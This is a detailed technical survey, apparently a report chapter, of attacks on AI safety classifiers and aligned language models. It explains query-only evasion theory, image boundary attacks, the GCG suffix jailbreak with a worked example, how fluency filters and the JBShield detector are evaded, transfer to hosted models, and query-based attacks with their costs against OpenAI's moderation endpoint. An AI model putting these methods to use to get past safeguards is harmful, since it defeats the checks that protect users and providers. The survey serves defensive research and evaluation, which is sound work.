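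When the flagged set is convex and the size of an alteration is the sum of the changes to separate features, an attacker can find close to the smallest alteration that evades the classifier. All alterations up to a given size form a diamond around the desired input, with two corners for each feature. The attacker queries the corners. If the classifier flags all of them, convexity implies that it flags everything inside the diamond, so any evasion must be larger. If it allows a corner, the attacker has an evasion of that size. The attacker then repeats the test at other sizes, using binary search to narrow the range. With 1,000 features and starting bounds a factor of 1,000 apart, seven rounds of at most 2,000 queries, or at most 14,000 in total, come within 10% of the minimum. Nelson and colleagues give a faster version and prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer than about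 one query per feature.

Small changes to the assumptions ruin these numbers. If the allowed set is the convex one, their method's query count grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. For 1,000 features that is on the order of 10¹⁵, which is polynomial and completely impractical. And if the flagged set is convex but the attacker measures cost by straight-line distance, Nelson and colleagues prove that every method needs at least

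[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((*D* − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case, where *D* is the number of features. For *D* = 100, getting within 10% of the minimum takes more than 10³⁷ queries, and getting within a factor of two takes about 1.3 million. A ball has no corners to check, so an allowed region could touch it in any direction, and the number of directions to rule out grows exponentially with *D*.

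### How few queries could be enough

The results so far mostly describe what particular methods achieve. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) instead studies the minimum number of queries that any attacker would need, even one with unlimited computing power who knows the learning algorithm and the kind of data behind the classifier. The only things this attacker doesn't know are the training examples and any random choices made in training. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a rule for altering inputs, so the task is closer to finding a universal jailbreak than to getting one request through. The attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could cause.

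Their bound comes from counting. A series of *q* yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2^*q* ways, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^*q* different rules. Suppose that any single rule works against at most a share *s* of the classifiers that training might have produced. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker needs 2^*q* × *s* to be at least 1 − κ, which gives

*q* ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / *s*).

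If each rule works against only one classifier in a million, and the attacker wants to succeed 99% of the time, the bound is 20 queries. The bound is this low because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. It also counts every verdict as a full bit of information. If the classifier allowed only 1% of the attacker's queries, collecting 20 bits would take roughly 250 queries.

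Głuch and Urbanke prove stronger bounds for some simple cases. One is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. For an artificial two-dimensional task, they show that the number of queries needed to attack such a classifier grows in proportion to the number of training examples, because an attacker learns almost nothing about the boundary in one region from a verdict in another. They argue that linear classifiers and neural networks might be far easier to attack, since what the attacker learns in one region is more likely to apply elsewhere.

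None of these theorems establishes how much an attacker can learn from a neural text classifier's yes-or-no answers, because the classifier's boundary need not be flat or convex. Its score depends on internal features computed from the whole text, and an attacker with decision-only access cannot see them or set them one at a time. Nelson and colleagues raise this difficulty for email, where every query must be a real message and it is generally hard to construct one with chosen features. They also assume a fixed classifier, whereas a provider that retrains daily, like the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, moves the boundary during the search.

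Without some assumption about a classifier's structure, an attacker has no guarantee that a search will take few queries. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that allows exactly two messages. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. Real safety classifiers are very different, since they have to allow almost all ordinary traffic. The theorems therefore don't show whether searching against a real classifier would take few queries or many, which has to be learned from experiments.

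### Walking along the boundary of an image classifier

Most of the early experiments with decision-only access used image classifiers. The attacker wants an image that looks like the original to a person but gets a different label. Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that already gets a different label, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label different.

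At each step, the attack first moves the altered image in a random direction that keeps it the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, the attack moves the image slightly closer to the original and checks again. It discards any move that restores the correct label. Over many steps, the image moves along the boundary to a point close to the original.

The step size has to suit the shape of the boundary. A smooth boundary looks flat close up, so about half of all short sideways moves leave the input misclassified. If far fewer than half succeed, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, and the attack shortens them. If about half or more succeed, it lengthens them. Verdicts are also most informative when the success rate is 50%, although Brendel and colleagues chose that rate for geometric reasons.

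The attack eventually found alterations about as small as those white-box methods found, but it needed far more predictions. On ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, it needed an average of 1.2 million predictions per image before it stopped improving. A leading white-box attack needed 16,000 predictions and the same number of gradient calculations. Most of the 1.2 million predictions went into shrinking an alteration that was already almost imperceptible.

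#### Estimating a gradient from verdicts

The Boundary Attack wastes the information in its failed moves. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well, to estimate which way the boundary faces. From a point *x* on the boundary, the attack sends *B* probes, each a small distance δ away in a random direction *u*. It records φ = +1 if the label at the probe is wrong, as the attacker wants, and φ = −1 if it is correct. The estimate is the average

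(1/*B*) × [φ(*x* + δ*u*₁) *u*₁ + … + φ(*x* + δ*u_B*) *u_B*].

The attacker averages the probed directions, multiplying each by +1 if it leads to the wrong label and by −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the input has two dimensions and the attacker probes north, east, south and west. If north and east get +1 and south and west get −1, the average points north-east, toward the region the attacker wants.

Each estimate is much less accurate when there are many dimensions. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, an estimate from 100 probes typically points about 82 degrees away from the true gradient, compared with about 90 degrees for a random guess. After each estimate, the attack moves the image in the estimated direction, then returns to the boundary with a binary search between the new point and the original image. It makes progress because it repeats these steps many times and uses more probes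 in later rounds.

The binary search has to be precise. In high dimensions nearly all random directions run almost parallel to the boundary, so even a small gap between the starting point and the boundary keeps nearly every probe on the same side. Chen and colleagues bound the share of probes that cross a gap *r* by

(2/*c*) exp(−*c*²/2), where *c* ≈ √(*d* − 2) × *r*/δ

and *d* is the number of dimensions. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, *d* is 150,528. If the gap is just 1% of the length of a probe, fewer than one probe in 3,500 crosses. Almost all the verdicts are then identical, and the estimate is useless.

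Using the failures helped most at moderate query budgets. Chen and colleagues measured the median distance between original and altered ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet-50. In the harder version of the task, the attacker must get one particular wrong label and starts from a real image that has that label.

| Median distance from the original | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
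|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, Boundary Attack | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| Any wrong label, HopSkipJump | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| A chosen label, Boundary Attack | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| A chosen label, HopSkipJump | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

If an attacker accepts any wrong label, 5,000 HopSkipJump queries produce an image closer to the original than 20,000 Boundary Attack queries do. If the attacker needs a particular label, the image is still a considerable distance from the original even after 20,000 HopSkipJump queries.

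Later methods reduced the counts further. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* puts the Boundary Attack's original requirement at over 100,000 queries for reliably small alterations, and the improvement since then at one to three orders of magnitude. Such figures depend on how small an alteration has to be. In the paper's own comparison, with a looser target, the Boundary Attack needed a median of 4,555 queries and HopSkipJump 1,752. An attack called RayS, which limits the largest change to any one pixel, met its target in 328. (In all these attacks, at least half of the queries landed on the side that a security system would flag.)

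Some of the progress came from choosing queries whose outcome is harder to predict. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without measuring the exact distance to the boundary in each. It tests them at an estimated median boundary distance, where a query is about as likely to cross the boundary as not. The paper reports that ADBA outperformed four leading decision-only attacks on six image classifiers.

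### What changes with text

These image attacks depend on very small changes to the input. A pixel's brightness can go from 0.50 to 0.51, but an attacker who replaces "boil" with "fry" cannot make half of the replacement. Replacing one token can leave a classifier's score almost unchanged or move it across the threshold. The mathematical guarantee for HopSkipJump's estimate assumes that the score's gradient changes gradually near the boundary and that the probes can be as small as necessary. The second assumption fails for text because the smallest possible change is a whole token.

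Averaging also stops working for text. An attacker can combine a hundred random probes of an image into a direction that predicts the effect of untried changes, but word substitutions can't be combined this way. If one synonym gets a sentence past the classifier, the attacker may guess that a similar word would too, but can't calculate which word to try next. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about two million versions that differ by a single token, and testing a few thousand of them reveals little about the rest.

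An attacker can still use a limited form of binary search. If 64 small edits turn a flagged text into an allowed one, at least one of them must flip the verdict, and six queries are enough to find an edit that flips it. This is close to the first step in Lowd and Meek's method. But the texts just before and after that edit may be gibberish, or the edit may have flipped the verdict by removing the harmful request.

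Images and text also differ greatly in how an attacker can measure success. A small change to an image preserves what it shows, so the attacker can use distance from the original as the measure. Text has no such measure, because adding the single word "never" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can preserve the meaning even if every word changes. The easiest way to get a text past a safety classifier is to make it harmless, and a search guided only by the classifier's verdicts will tend to do that. The attacker therefore has to check separately that the main model still understands the request and gives a useful answer.

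Attackers do have some freedom with text that they lack with images. An altered photograph has to stay very close to the original, but a jailbreak can be any length and however strange, provided the main model can interpret it. There may therefore be many more successful inputs to find. An attacker can also get a gradual signal by testing one candidate wrapper on many requests and counting the flags, which takes the number of queries given by the sample-size calculation above. A decision-only search is harder with discrete text but still possible, and in 2026 researchers reported one that succeeded against language-model safeguards.

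## What does greedy coordinate gradient do, and what access does it need?

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), is the best-known gradient-based attack on language models. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string of tokens, called a suffix, which it improves one replacement at a time. To choose which replacements to try, it uses the gradient to estimate how much every token in the vocabulary would help, all at once. Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights (white-box access), so an attacker targeting a hosted model has to start with a surrogate model whose weights they have.

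### The loss

The search needs a number to reduce, called the loss. Zou and colleagues were attacking refusal training, so they chose a target *y*, the opening words of an answer that agrees to the request and restates it. The loss is

*L*(*x*) = −ln *p*(*y* | *x*) = −[ln *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + ln *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …],

where *x* is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the target. If the model would open with the target one time in a million, the loss is 13.8. At one time in two, it is 0.69.

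The formula does not score the rest of the answer. Zou and colleagues rely on the fact that a model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to provide the content. The target restates the request because, if it were only "sure", a suffix that changed the subject, for instance by asking for a joke, would also score well.

### One iteration

GCG represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. No text corresponds to a list with fractions in it, but the model can still process one, so the loss has a gradient. Let *g*(*i*, *v*) be the rate at which the loss changes as the entry for word *v* at position *i* increases. Replacing the current token *xᵢ* with *v* should then change the loss by about

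*g*(*i*, *v*) − *g*(*i*, *xᵢ*).

One forward and one backward pass through the model produce this estimate for every position and every word. GCG then does the following:

1. For each position, it shortlists the *k* words with the lowest *g*(*i*, *v*).
2. It draws *B* candidates at random. Each is the current string with one token replaced by a word from that position's shortlist.
3. It runs the model on every candidate and calculates the exact loss.
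4. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and starts again.

In the main experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens, *k* was 256 and *B* was 512. Vicuna, one of the target models, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there were 640,000 possible single replacements. The shortlists reduced these to 5,120, and each iteration tested about a tenth of them. The published algorithm keeps the best candidate even if it is worse than the current string, so the loss sometimes rises.

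### A worked example

Suppose a classifier flags cooking instructions. Its vocabulary is "boil", "warm", "the", "egg" and "tea", and the string is "boil the egg". The classifier adds 4 points for each "boil", 3 for each "warm" or "egg", 1 for each "tea" and 0 for each "the", and it flags any string that totals 2 points or more.

With these rules alone the classifier would be strictly linear, and the gradient's estimates would be exact. To make the example more realistic, the classifier also subtracts 4 points when "boil" and "tea" occur together, since the message is then probably about a drink. Writing *n* for the number of times a word occurs, the score is

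*S* = 4*n*(boil) + 3*n*(warm) + 3*n*(egg) + *n*(tea) − 4*n*(boil)*n*(tea).

"Boil the egg" scores 7. The attacker wants a lower score, so the score is the loss. At every position the gradient is 4 for "boil", 3 for "warm" and "egg", 0 for "the", and 1 − 4 = −3 for "tea", because the string already contains one "boil". With *k* = 2, the shortlist for each position is "tea" and "the". Suppose the random draw picks these four candidates:

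| Candidate | Estimated change | Exact change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea the egg | −7 | −3 | 4 |
| boil the tea | −6 | −6 | 1 |
| the the egg | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| boil tea egg | −3 | −3 | 4 |

The gradient ranks "tea the egg" first, with an estimated score of 0. It measures the effect of adding a little "tea" while "boil" is still there, so it counts the 4-point discount. But the actual replacement removes "boil" and with it the discount. The exact test shows this, and GCG moves to "boil the tea", which the classifier allows. If the draw had missed that candidate, GCG would have moved to "the the egg" and continued from there.

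The example lets the search change the whole string, so the message stops being about eggs. A real GCG attack avoids this by changing only the suffix.

### What GCG added to AutoPrompt

HotFlip, a method from 2017, makes the replacement that the gradient ranks first, without testing it. In the example, it would choose "tea the egg", which would still be flagged. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) added the exact test in *AutoPrompt*, for the harmless purpose of finding prompts that reveal what a language model has learned. With the tokens that AutoPrompt found, the language model RoBERTa could tell positive film reviews from negative ones with 91% accuracy and no further training.

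AutoPrompt picks one position and tests replacements only there. If it picked the first position in the example, it would end up with "the the egg". GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. Zou and colleagues found that this change made a large difference on the harder tasks.

| Task | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model write an exact harmful string | Vicuna-7B | 25% | 88% |
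| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3% | 57% |
| Get an answer to one request, with its own suffix | Vicuna-7B | 95% | 99% |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45% | 56% |
| Get answers to 100 new requests with one suffix | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 84% |

To find one suffix that works on many requests, GCG adds up the losses over 25 training requests, including each new request only after the suffix works on the earlier ones. On Llama 2, the shared suffix succeeded on 84% of requests it had not been trained on, while separate suffixes succeeded on 56% of the requests they were built for. Optimising a universal jailbreak over many requests at once may therefore not reduce an attacker's success rate.

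### What a run costs

A run of 500 iterations with 512 candidates each takes 256,000 candidate evaluations. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) puts the budget at 513,000 evaluations over two models, which matches 512 candidates and one gradient calculation per iteration on each model. A universal suffix takes more evaluations because GCG tests each candidate on every request added so far. With 25 requests, the total could approach 6.4 million evaluations per model.

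These evaluations are nearly free on the attacker's own hardware. The experiments on open models in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, by Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), took several days on two to eight data-centre graphics processors. On a hosted service, 256,000 queries would cost $1,280 and take almost 18 days at the half a cent per query and ten queries a minute assumed earlier. The service would not return the gradient, and in most cases it would not return the loss either.

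GCG requires a lot of computation, even for a white-box attack. Jain and colleagues estimate that it needs 100,000 to a million times as much as attacks on image classifiers, where one to five gradient calculations can be enough. Part of the reason is that the gradient, which Hayase and colleagues call a "rather weak signal", is a poor guide to the effect of replacing a whole token. Their improved version first tries one replacement at each position and then focuses on the most promising position. This roughly halves the number of evaluations needed for the same success rate. They and others have also replaced the gradient with queries to the target.

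### Attacking an answer or a verdict

Zou and colleagues' loss applies to a model that writes answers. Against a safety classifier, the attacker needs no target sentence and can minimise the harm score itself. Some classifiers are language models that reply "Yes" for harmful or "No" for harmless. For these, the loss can be

*L*(*x*) = *z*(Yes) − *z*(No),

where *z* is the raw score that the model gives each word before converting the scores to probabilities. The verdict changes when the difference falls below zero. For a classifier with several categories of harm, Hayase and colleagues used the sum of the category scores.

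*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested the Yes/No loss on an open-weights classifier that researchers use to grade jailbreaks. The attack added a 20-token suffix and left the harmful text unchanged. With 50 iterations of 32 candidates, or 1,600 evaluations, it reversed the verdict in 21 of 30 cases (70%, 95% interval 54% to 86%). The paper treats this rate as a lower bound because a standard GCG run uses more than 100 times as many evaluations. However, the nine remaining cases still had a harm probability of at least 0.93 at the end, so it is unclear how much a larger budget would help. A search through a fixed library of wrappers, guided by the same classifier's score, reversed only 1 of 15 verdicts.

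To defeat a complete system, the suffix must also leave the main model willing to answer. The attacker can add the losses for the classifier's verdict and the main model's answer, but a token replacement that lowers one loss may raise the other. An output classifier is even harder to target, because the suffix can influence it only through what the main model writes.

### Fluency filters

GCG picks tokens purely for their effect on the loss, so its suffixes rarely look like ordinary language. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find odd-looking strings that have the same effect on a model as ordinary prompts. Nouns and punctuation had the most influence in these strings. In the two models whose training data they could check, the strings used rarer words than the ordinary prompts. A simple classifier that read a few of the model's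 internal activations told the two kinds of prompt apart with high accuracy.

A provider can look for such strings with a fluency filter, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of

−(1/*n*) × [ln *p*(*x*₁) + ln *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + ln *p*(*xₙ* | *x*₁, …, *xₙ*₋₁)].

Jain and colleagues set their filter's limit at the highest perplexity in a standard collection of harmful requests, so it passed all of those requests when they had no suffix. On five small open models, it let through at most 1% of the GCG prompts. But it also blocked 6% of ordinary instructions, and a version that checked ten tokens at a time blocked 9%. A provider could hardly reject that much normal traffic, but it could send the flagged prompts for a closer check.

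An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss:

*L* = (1 − α) × *L*(target) + α × *L*(perplexity).

With α = 0.1, nearly all the suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the ten-token version. At that setting, the attack worked little better than sending the request with no suffix. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens helped the attack, which then succeeded against the model 52% of the time and passed the ten-token filter 32% of the time. These results come from 2023 optimisers, and Jain and colleagues left open whether better ones would defeat the filter.

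### The JBShield test

Changing the loss worked much better against JBShield, a detector that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. JBShield measures one signal of toxic content and another of jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its developers had reported that no GCG-based attack succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, May 2026) repeated the test with an adaptive attack, one designed for this defence. The attacker had full access to the model and the detector, and a budget of 600 iterations per request.

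Their version of GCG looked for suffixes that weaken both the model's internal refusal signal and the detector's toxic signal. It produced suffixes for 88 of 100 requests, and 47 of those suffixes (53.4%) evaded the detector and drew a harmful answer. The search took only about 40 iterations on average. A simpler loss that targeted the toxic signal alone also succeeded on 47 requests. The main weakness therefore seems to be JBShield's rule that both signals must be high, since an attacker has to suppress only one.

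Derya and Sunar then built a replacement detector. It measures the refusal signal at three layers of the model and at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It compares these with the numbers for ordinary prompts, both harmless and openly harmful, and flags a prompt that resembles neither group. Openly harmful requests therefore pass, and the model itself has to refuse them. The new detector caught all 164 of the suffix attacks that Derya and Sunar had collected against JBShield at a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, and 133 at a threshold that flagged 1%.

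Derya and Sunar also attacked the new detector with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took an average of 514.5 iterations across all runs, 13 times as many as before. Weakening the refusal signal was still easy, but a suffix that did so rarely kept all 15 numbers in the normal range. Successful runs took 181 iterations on average, while most of the others used nearly all of the 600 allowed. This suggests that raising the limit would add successes slowly, though they did not test it.

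The 7% applies to one model with 8 billion parameters and to attacks that add a suffix. The rebuilt detector caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes fluent jailbreaks, compared with 77% for the original JBShield. It also caught fewer ordinary GCG prompts, 88% compared with 98%.

### Transfer from a surrogate

An attacker without the target's weights can run the whole search on surrogate models, then send the target only the finished suffixes, using a handful of queries. Zou and colleagues built three suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and made a fourth by joining the three. They tried the suffixes on 388 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any of the four worked.

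| Target in 2023 | Request alone | Best of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

The success rate was low for Claude 2 but higher for its predecessor, so the developer alone cannot explain the low figure. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack did well on the GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled those models. They also found that a longer search can make the attack less effective on hosted models. The success rate there rose during the first half of the 500 iterations and then started to fall, even though the loss on the surrogates did not get worse, because the suffix was adapting to peculiarities of the surrogates.

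Later tests found much less transfer. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, could not reproduce the GPT-4 result and suggests that OpenAI may have patched the model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested suffixes across 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were very hard to break even when the search ran directly on them. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), suffixes transferred better from a model with stronger safety training to a weaker one than in the other direction.

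Better optimisers have not solved the transfer problem. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports an improved method whose suffix, built on Vicuna, had an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. This fits the explanation that Vicuna is a good surrogate mainly for the model whose outputs it was trained on.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested the most recent hosted models for which there are figures, using instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Suffixes built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The success rate was 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and between about 22% and 36% on other Qwen models. These rates overstate how often the attack transfers, because they cover only cases in which it had already worked on Qwen3-4B.

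Suffixes may not transfer even between closely related models. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that retrains a small added part of a model. Suffixes almost never transferred between the original model and the retrained one, in either direction. Transfer is also harder when the attacker wants exact wording. Hayase and colleagues built suffixes on one size of Vicuna to make another size write a specific string, and none worked.

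There is less evidence about transfer between safety classifiers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) attacked a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and compared its scores with those of Meta's Llama Guard. The GCG suffixes made the two disagree strongly enough to raise an alarm in 37 of 49 cases, compared with 6 of 49 for random tokens of the same length. If the suffixes had fooled both classifiers equally, the scores would have fallen together, so at least for this pair, most suffixes seem to have exploited weaknesses specific to the DeBERTa classifier. A provider running a second classifier could use such disagreement as a warning.

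If a provider keeps its classifier's weights secret, a GCG attacker has to depend on how closely some available model resembles the classifier. The attacker can measure that resemblance only by querying the classifier, which a pure transfer attack doesn't do until its search is finished.

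## Can the same search run on queries instead of gradients?

The same search can run on queries if the target returns scores. In February 2024, Hayase and colleagues pointed out that each GCG iteration has a low-compute filter that proposes promising token replacements and an exact test that runs the model on each one and picks the best. Only the filter uses gradients. The exact test needs just the loss for each candidate, which an attacker can calculate if a hosted service returns scores or token probabilities.

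Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), therefore replaces the filter with one that doesn't need the target's weights. In the main version, a surrogate model on the attacker's hardware ranks a large batch of one-token variants. The attacker sends the highest-ranked few to the target and keeps the ones that score best.

GCQ can use a much worse surrogate than a pure transfer attack would require, because it tests the surrogate's suggestions on the target at every step. Pure transfer between two sizes of Vicuna had failed every time, but GCQ succeeded on 38.8% of strings with the 13-billion-parameter model as the surrogate and the 7-billion-parameter model as the target. The rate was 79.1% when the 7-billion-parameter model was its own surrogate, so a close match still helps a great deal.

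GCQ can also run without a surrogate, trying replacements at random. On Vicuna 7B, this version still outperformed the original GCG by about 30% for the same number of loss evaluations, because it finds the most promising position first. Since that step roughly halves the evaluations when the gradient is available, the gradient itself saves only about a third of the queries.

### Exact strings from GPT-3.5 Turbo

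The first hosted target was GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a given text. The task was to make it write each of 574 harmful strings word for word. The attacker already has each string, so success demonstrates control over the model but extracts no information from it.

The filter was Mistral 7B, an open model with no refusal training. A suffix built only on Mistral would have been unlikely to transfer well because there were no refusals to overcome, but Mistral could still estimate which replacements made a string more likely. At each iteration, it ranked 8,192 variants, and the target scored 32 of them.

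Hayase and colleagues set a limit of $1 per string. They obtained 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each and 86.0% for at most 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80, or about 14 cents per string.

Much of the success came from the starting prompt, which repeated the target string as often as would fit. For 161 of the 574 strings (28%), the model continued the repetition without any search. When the researchers reran the search on the first 20 strings from a random starting prompt, only two succeeded. Most of the failures in the main experiment were strings too long to fit in the 20-token prompt. The success rate for strings of up to 20 tokens was 97.9%, and a 40-token prompt with a $2 limit later produced all 39 of the longer strings that had failed.

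The service also gave slightly different probabilities each time it received the same input. About 90% of the prompts produced their string again on a second try.

### Two safety classifiers

GCQ needed no surrogate against OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which then ran text-moderation-007. The attack searched for a suffix that would lower the sum of the category scores when added to a harmful text, and it counted as a success if the endpoint raised no flags. The search used only the scores, so the attacker didn't need to know the thresholds, which OpenAI did not publish.

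Hayase and colleagues built a separate suffix for each text. They also built universal suffixes on 20 training texts and tested them on the other 554. They also ran the per-text attack on Llama Guard 7B, an early version of Meta's open-weights classifier. The endpoint accepted up to 32 inputs per request, so the table converts requests into queries, counting each input as one query.

| Classifier | Suffix | Suffix length | Queries | Texts with no flags |
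|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-moderation-007 | universal | 20 tokens | 64,000 (2,000 requests) | 99.2% |
| text-moderation-007 | universal | 5 tokens | 1.28 million (40,000 requests) | 94.8% |
| text-moderation-007 | one per text | 20 tokens | up to 320 per text | 91.4% |
| text-moderation-007 | one per text | 5 tokens | up to 320 per text | 83.8% |
| Llama Guard 7B | one per text | 20 tokens | up to 320 per text | 87% |
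| Llama Guard 7B | one per text | 5 tokens | up to 320 per text | 59% |

With more queries, the separate attacks approached 100% on both classifiers.

The moderation percentages are inflated because the endpoint did not flag 197 of the 574 texts (34%) even without a suffix. If those texts count as successes, an overall rate of 83.8% means the attack worked on about 75% of the texts that the endpoint would otherwise have flagged. The 99.2% rate barely changes, to about 99%.

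The universal suffix took 64,000 queries to find and takes one query per text to use. Separate attacks take 320 queries each, so the universal suffix uses fewer queries overall only after about 200 texts. The break-even point is higher if some separate attacks succeed early and stop before 320 queries. The shorter universal suffix took 20 times as many queries and had a lower success rate, presumably because the search had only five tokens to change.

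These attacks had an easier task than a jailbreak because no main model had to interpret or answer the resulting prompt. The suffixes also contained many apparently random tokens, so Hayase and colleagues expected a perplexity filter to detect them.

Neither OpenAI system is current. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down text-moderation-007 on 27 October 2025, recommending omni-moderation as its replacement, and was due to shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct on 28 September 2026. Meta has released several newer versions of Llama Guard, but anyone who kept the weights can still run the older version.

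The replacement for the moderation model is a different classifier, built on GPT-4o, so the success rates above do not apply to it, but access is much the same. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) advertises scores that correspond more closely to the actual probability of a violation, which helps developers who set their own thresholds. An application that relies on a public endpoint cannot fully hide its classifier's scores, because even if it shows users only a verdict, anyone can open a developer account and send the same text to the endpoint.

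### What a verdict hides

Suppose a classifier flags every string that scores 0.5 or more, and replacing one token would lower the score of the attacker's string from 0.97 to 0.94. An attacker with score access keeps the replacement and looks for the next one. An attacker with decision-only access sees that both strings are flagged and can't tell that the replacement helped.

The loss compounds over a whole search. Suppose that throughout the search, one random replacement in 32 lowers the score by 0.03 and the rest do nothing useful. The attacker needs 16 improvements to get from 0.97 to 0.49. If the attacker can see scores, each improvement takes 32 queries to find on average, or about 512 in total. If the attacker sees only verdicts, the first 15 improvements are undetectable. An attacker who made 16 random replacements before checking the verdict would get all of them right with probability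 (1/32)¹⁶, or about one in 10²⁴.

Real classifiers are less orderly than this. A single word sometimes changes the score a lot, and near the threshold even a small improvement changes the verdict. An attacker who sees only verdicts can succeed, but needs some way other than the score to tell which changes help.

A score is also useful to the attacker only if its random variation is smaller than the improvements the attacker is looking for. Hayase and colleagues sent one input to the moderation endpoint 1,000 times, and its highest category score averaged 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.0004. If higher scores vary as little, a drop from 0.97 to 0.94 is 75 times the standard deviation, and a single query is enough to detect it.

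### How OpenAI restricted token probabilities

For a model that writes answers, the closest thing to a score is the probability it assigns to each token. Services usually report the logarithm of this probability, called a logprob. Developers use logprobs to judge how confident a model is, and GCQ used them to calculate how likely GPT-3.5 was to write the target string.

OpenAI narrowed this channel in two steps. Around September 2023 it stopped reporting logprobs for text that the user supplies, leaving only those for text that the model generates. Previously an attacker could send the prompt and the target string together and read off the probability of the whole string. Hayase and colleagues could still reconstruct that number from other features, at a higher price. For a prompt of *m* tokens and a target of *t* tokens, the cost of scoring one candidate rose from about *m* + *t* tokens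 to

*mt* + *t*(*t* + 1)/2.

With 20 tokens each, that is 610 tokens instead of 40, about 15 times as many. Dropping bad candidates partway through reduced the total computation by about 30%.

The GPT-3.5 results date from after this first restriction. Even then, each string cost ten cents, which almost any attacker could afford.

The second step came in March 2024 and had a different cause. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that anyone could reconstruct the final layer of some hosted models from their token probabilities. For two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, this cost less than $20. The attack was cheap because OpenAI let users view logprobs while also adjusting how likely the model was to choose particular tokens, a setting called logit bias. Each feature has legitimate uses, and Carlini and colleagues suggested forbidding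 only the combination. After they disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services.

OpenAI stopped applying logit bias to the reported logprobs, though the bias still influenced which tokens the model chose. A developer dated the change to 3 March in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The developer was trying to track the probabilities of a few chosen tokens and asked for another way to do it, so the restriction also hindered ordinary users.

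Hayase and colleagues wrote that their attack was still possible in May 2024 but would be "significantly more expensive", though they did not measure the increase. Carlini and colleagues' attack depended on the same information, so their results give some indication. They put the saving from having both features at about a factor of ten. When logprobs were visible, their most efficient method took 0.25 queries to recover the model's raw score for one token. The methods that worked without logprobs took 3.7 to 10 queries, or 15 to 40 times as many.

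If GCQ's costs rose tenfold, a 10-cent string would cost a dollar. The increase would hardly matter to an attacker who wants one string, but it would add up for one who wants thousands, and the extra queries would also give the provider more to detect. Carlini and colleagues doubted that providers could hide this information completely in the long run, because developers want it and attackers can partly infer it from other settings.

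None of these changes affected the scores from the moderation endpoint. A hosted classifier that returns only a verdict has no scores to restrict, and Hayase and colleagues left attacks that don't use probabilities to future work.

### Training a copy of the guardrail

An attacker who sees only a guardrail's verdicts can try to get gradients from a surrogate model instead. They send the guardrail many inputs, record its responses and train the surrogate to respond in the same way. Because they have the surrogate's weights, they can compute its gradients.

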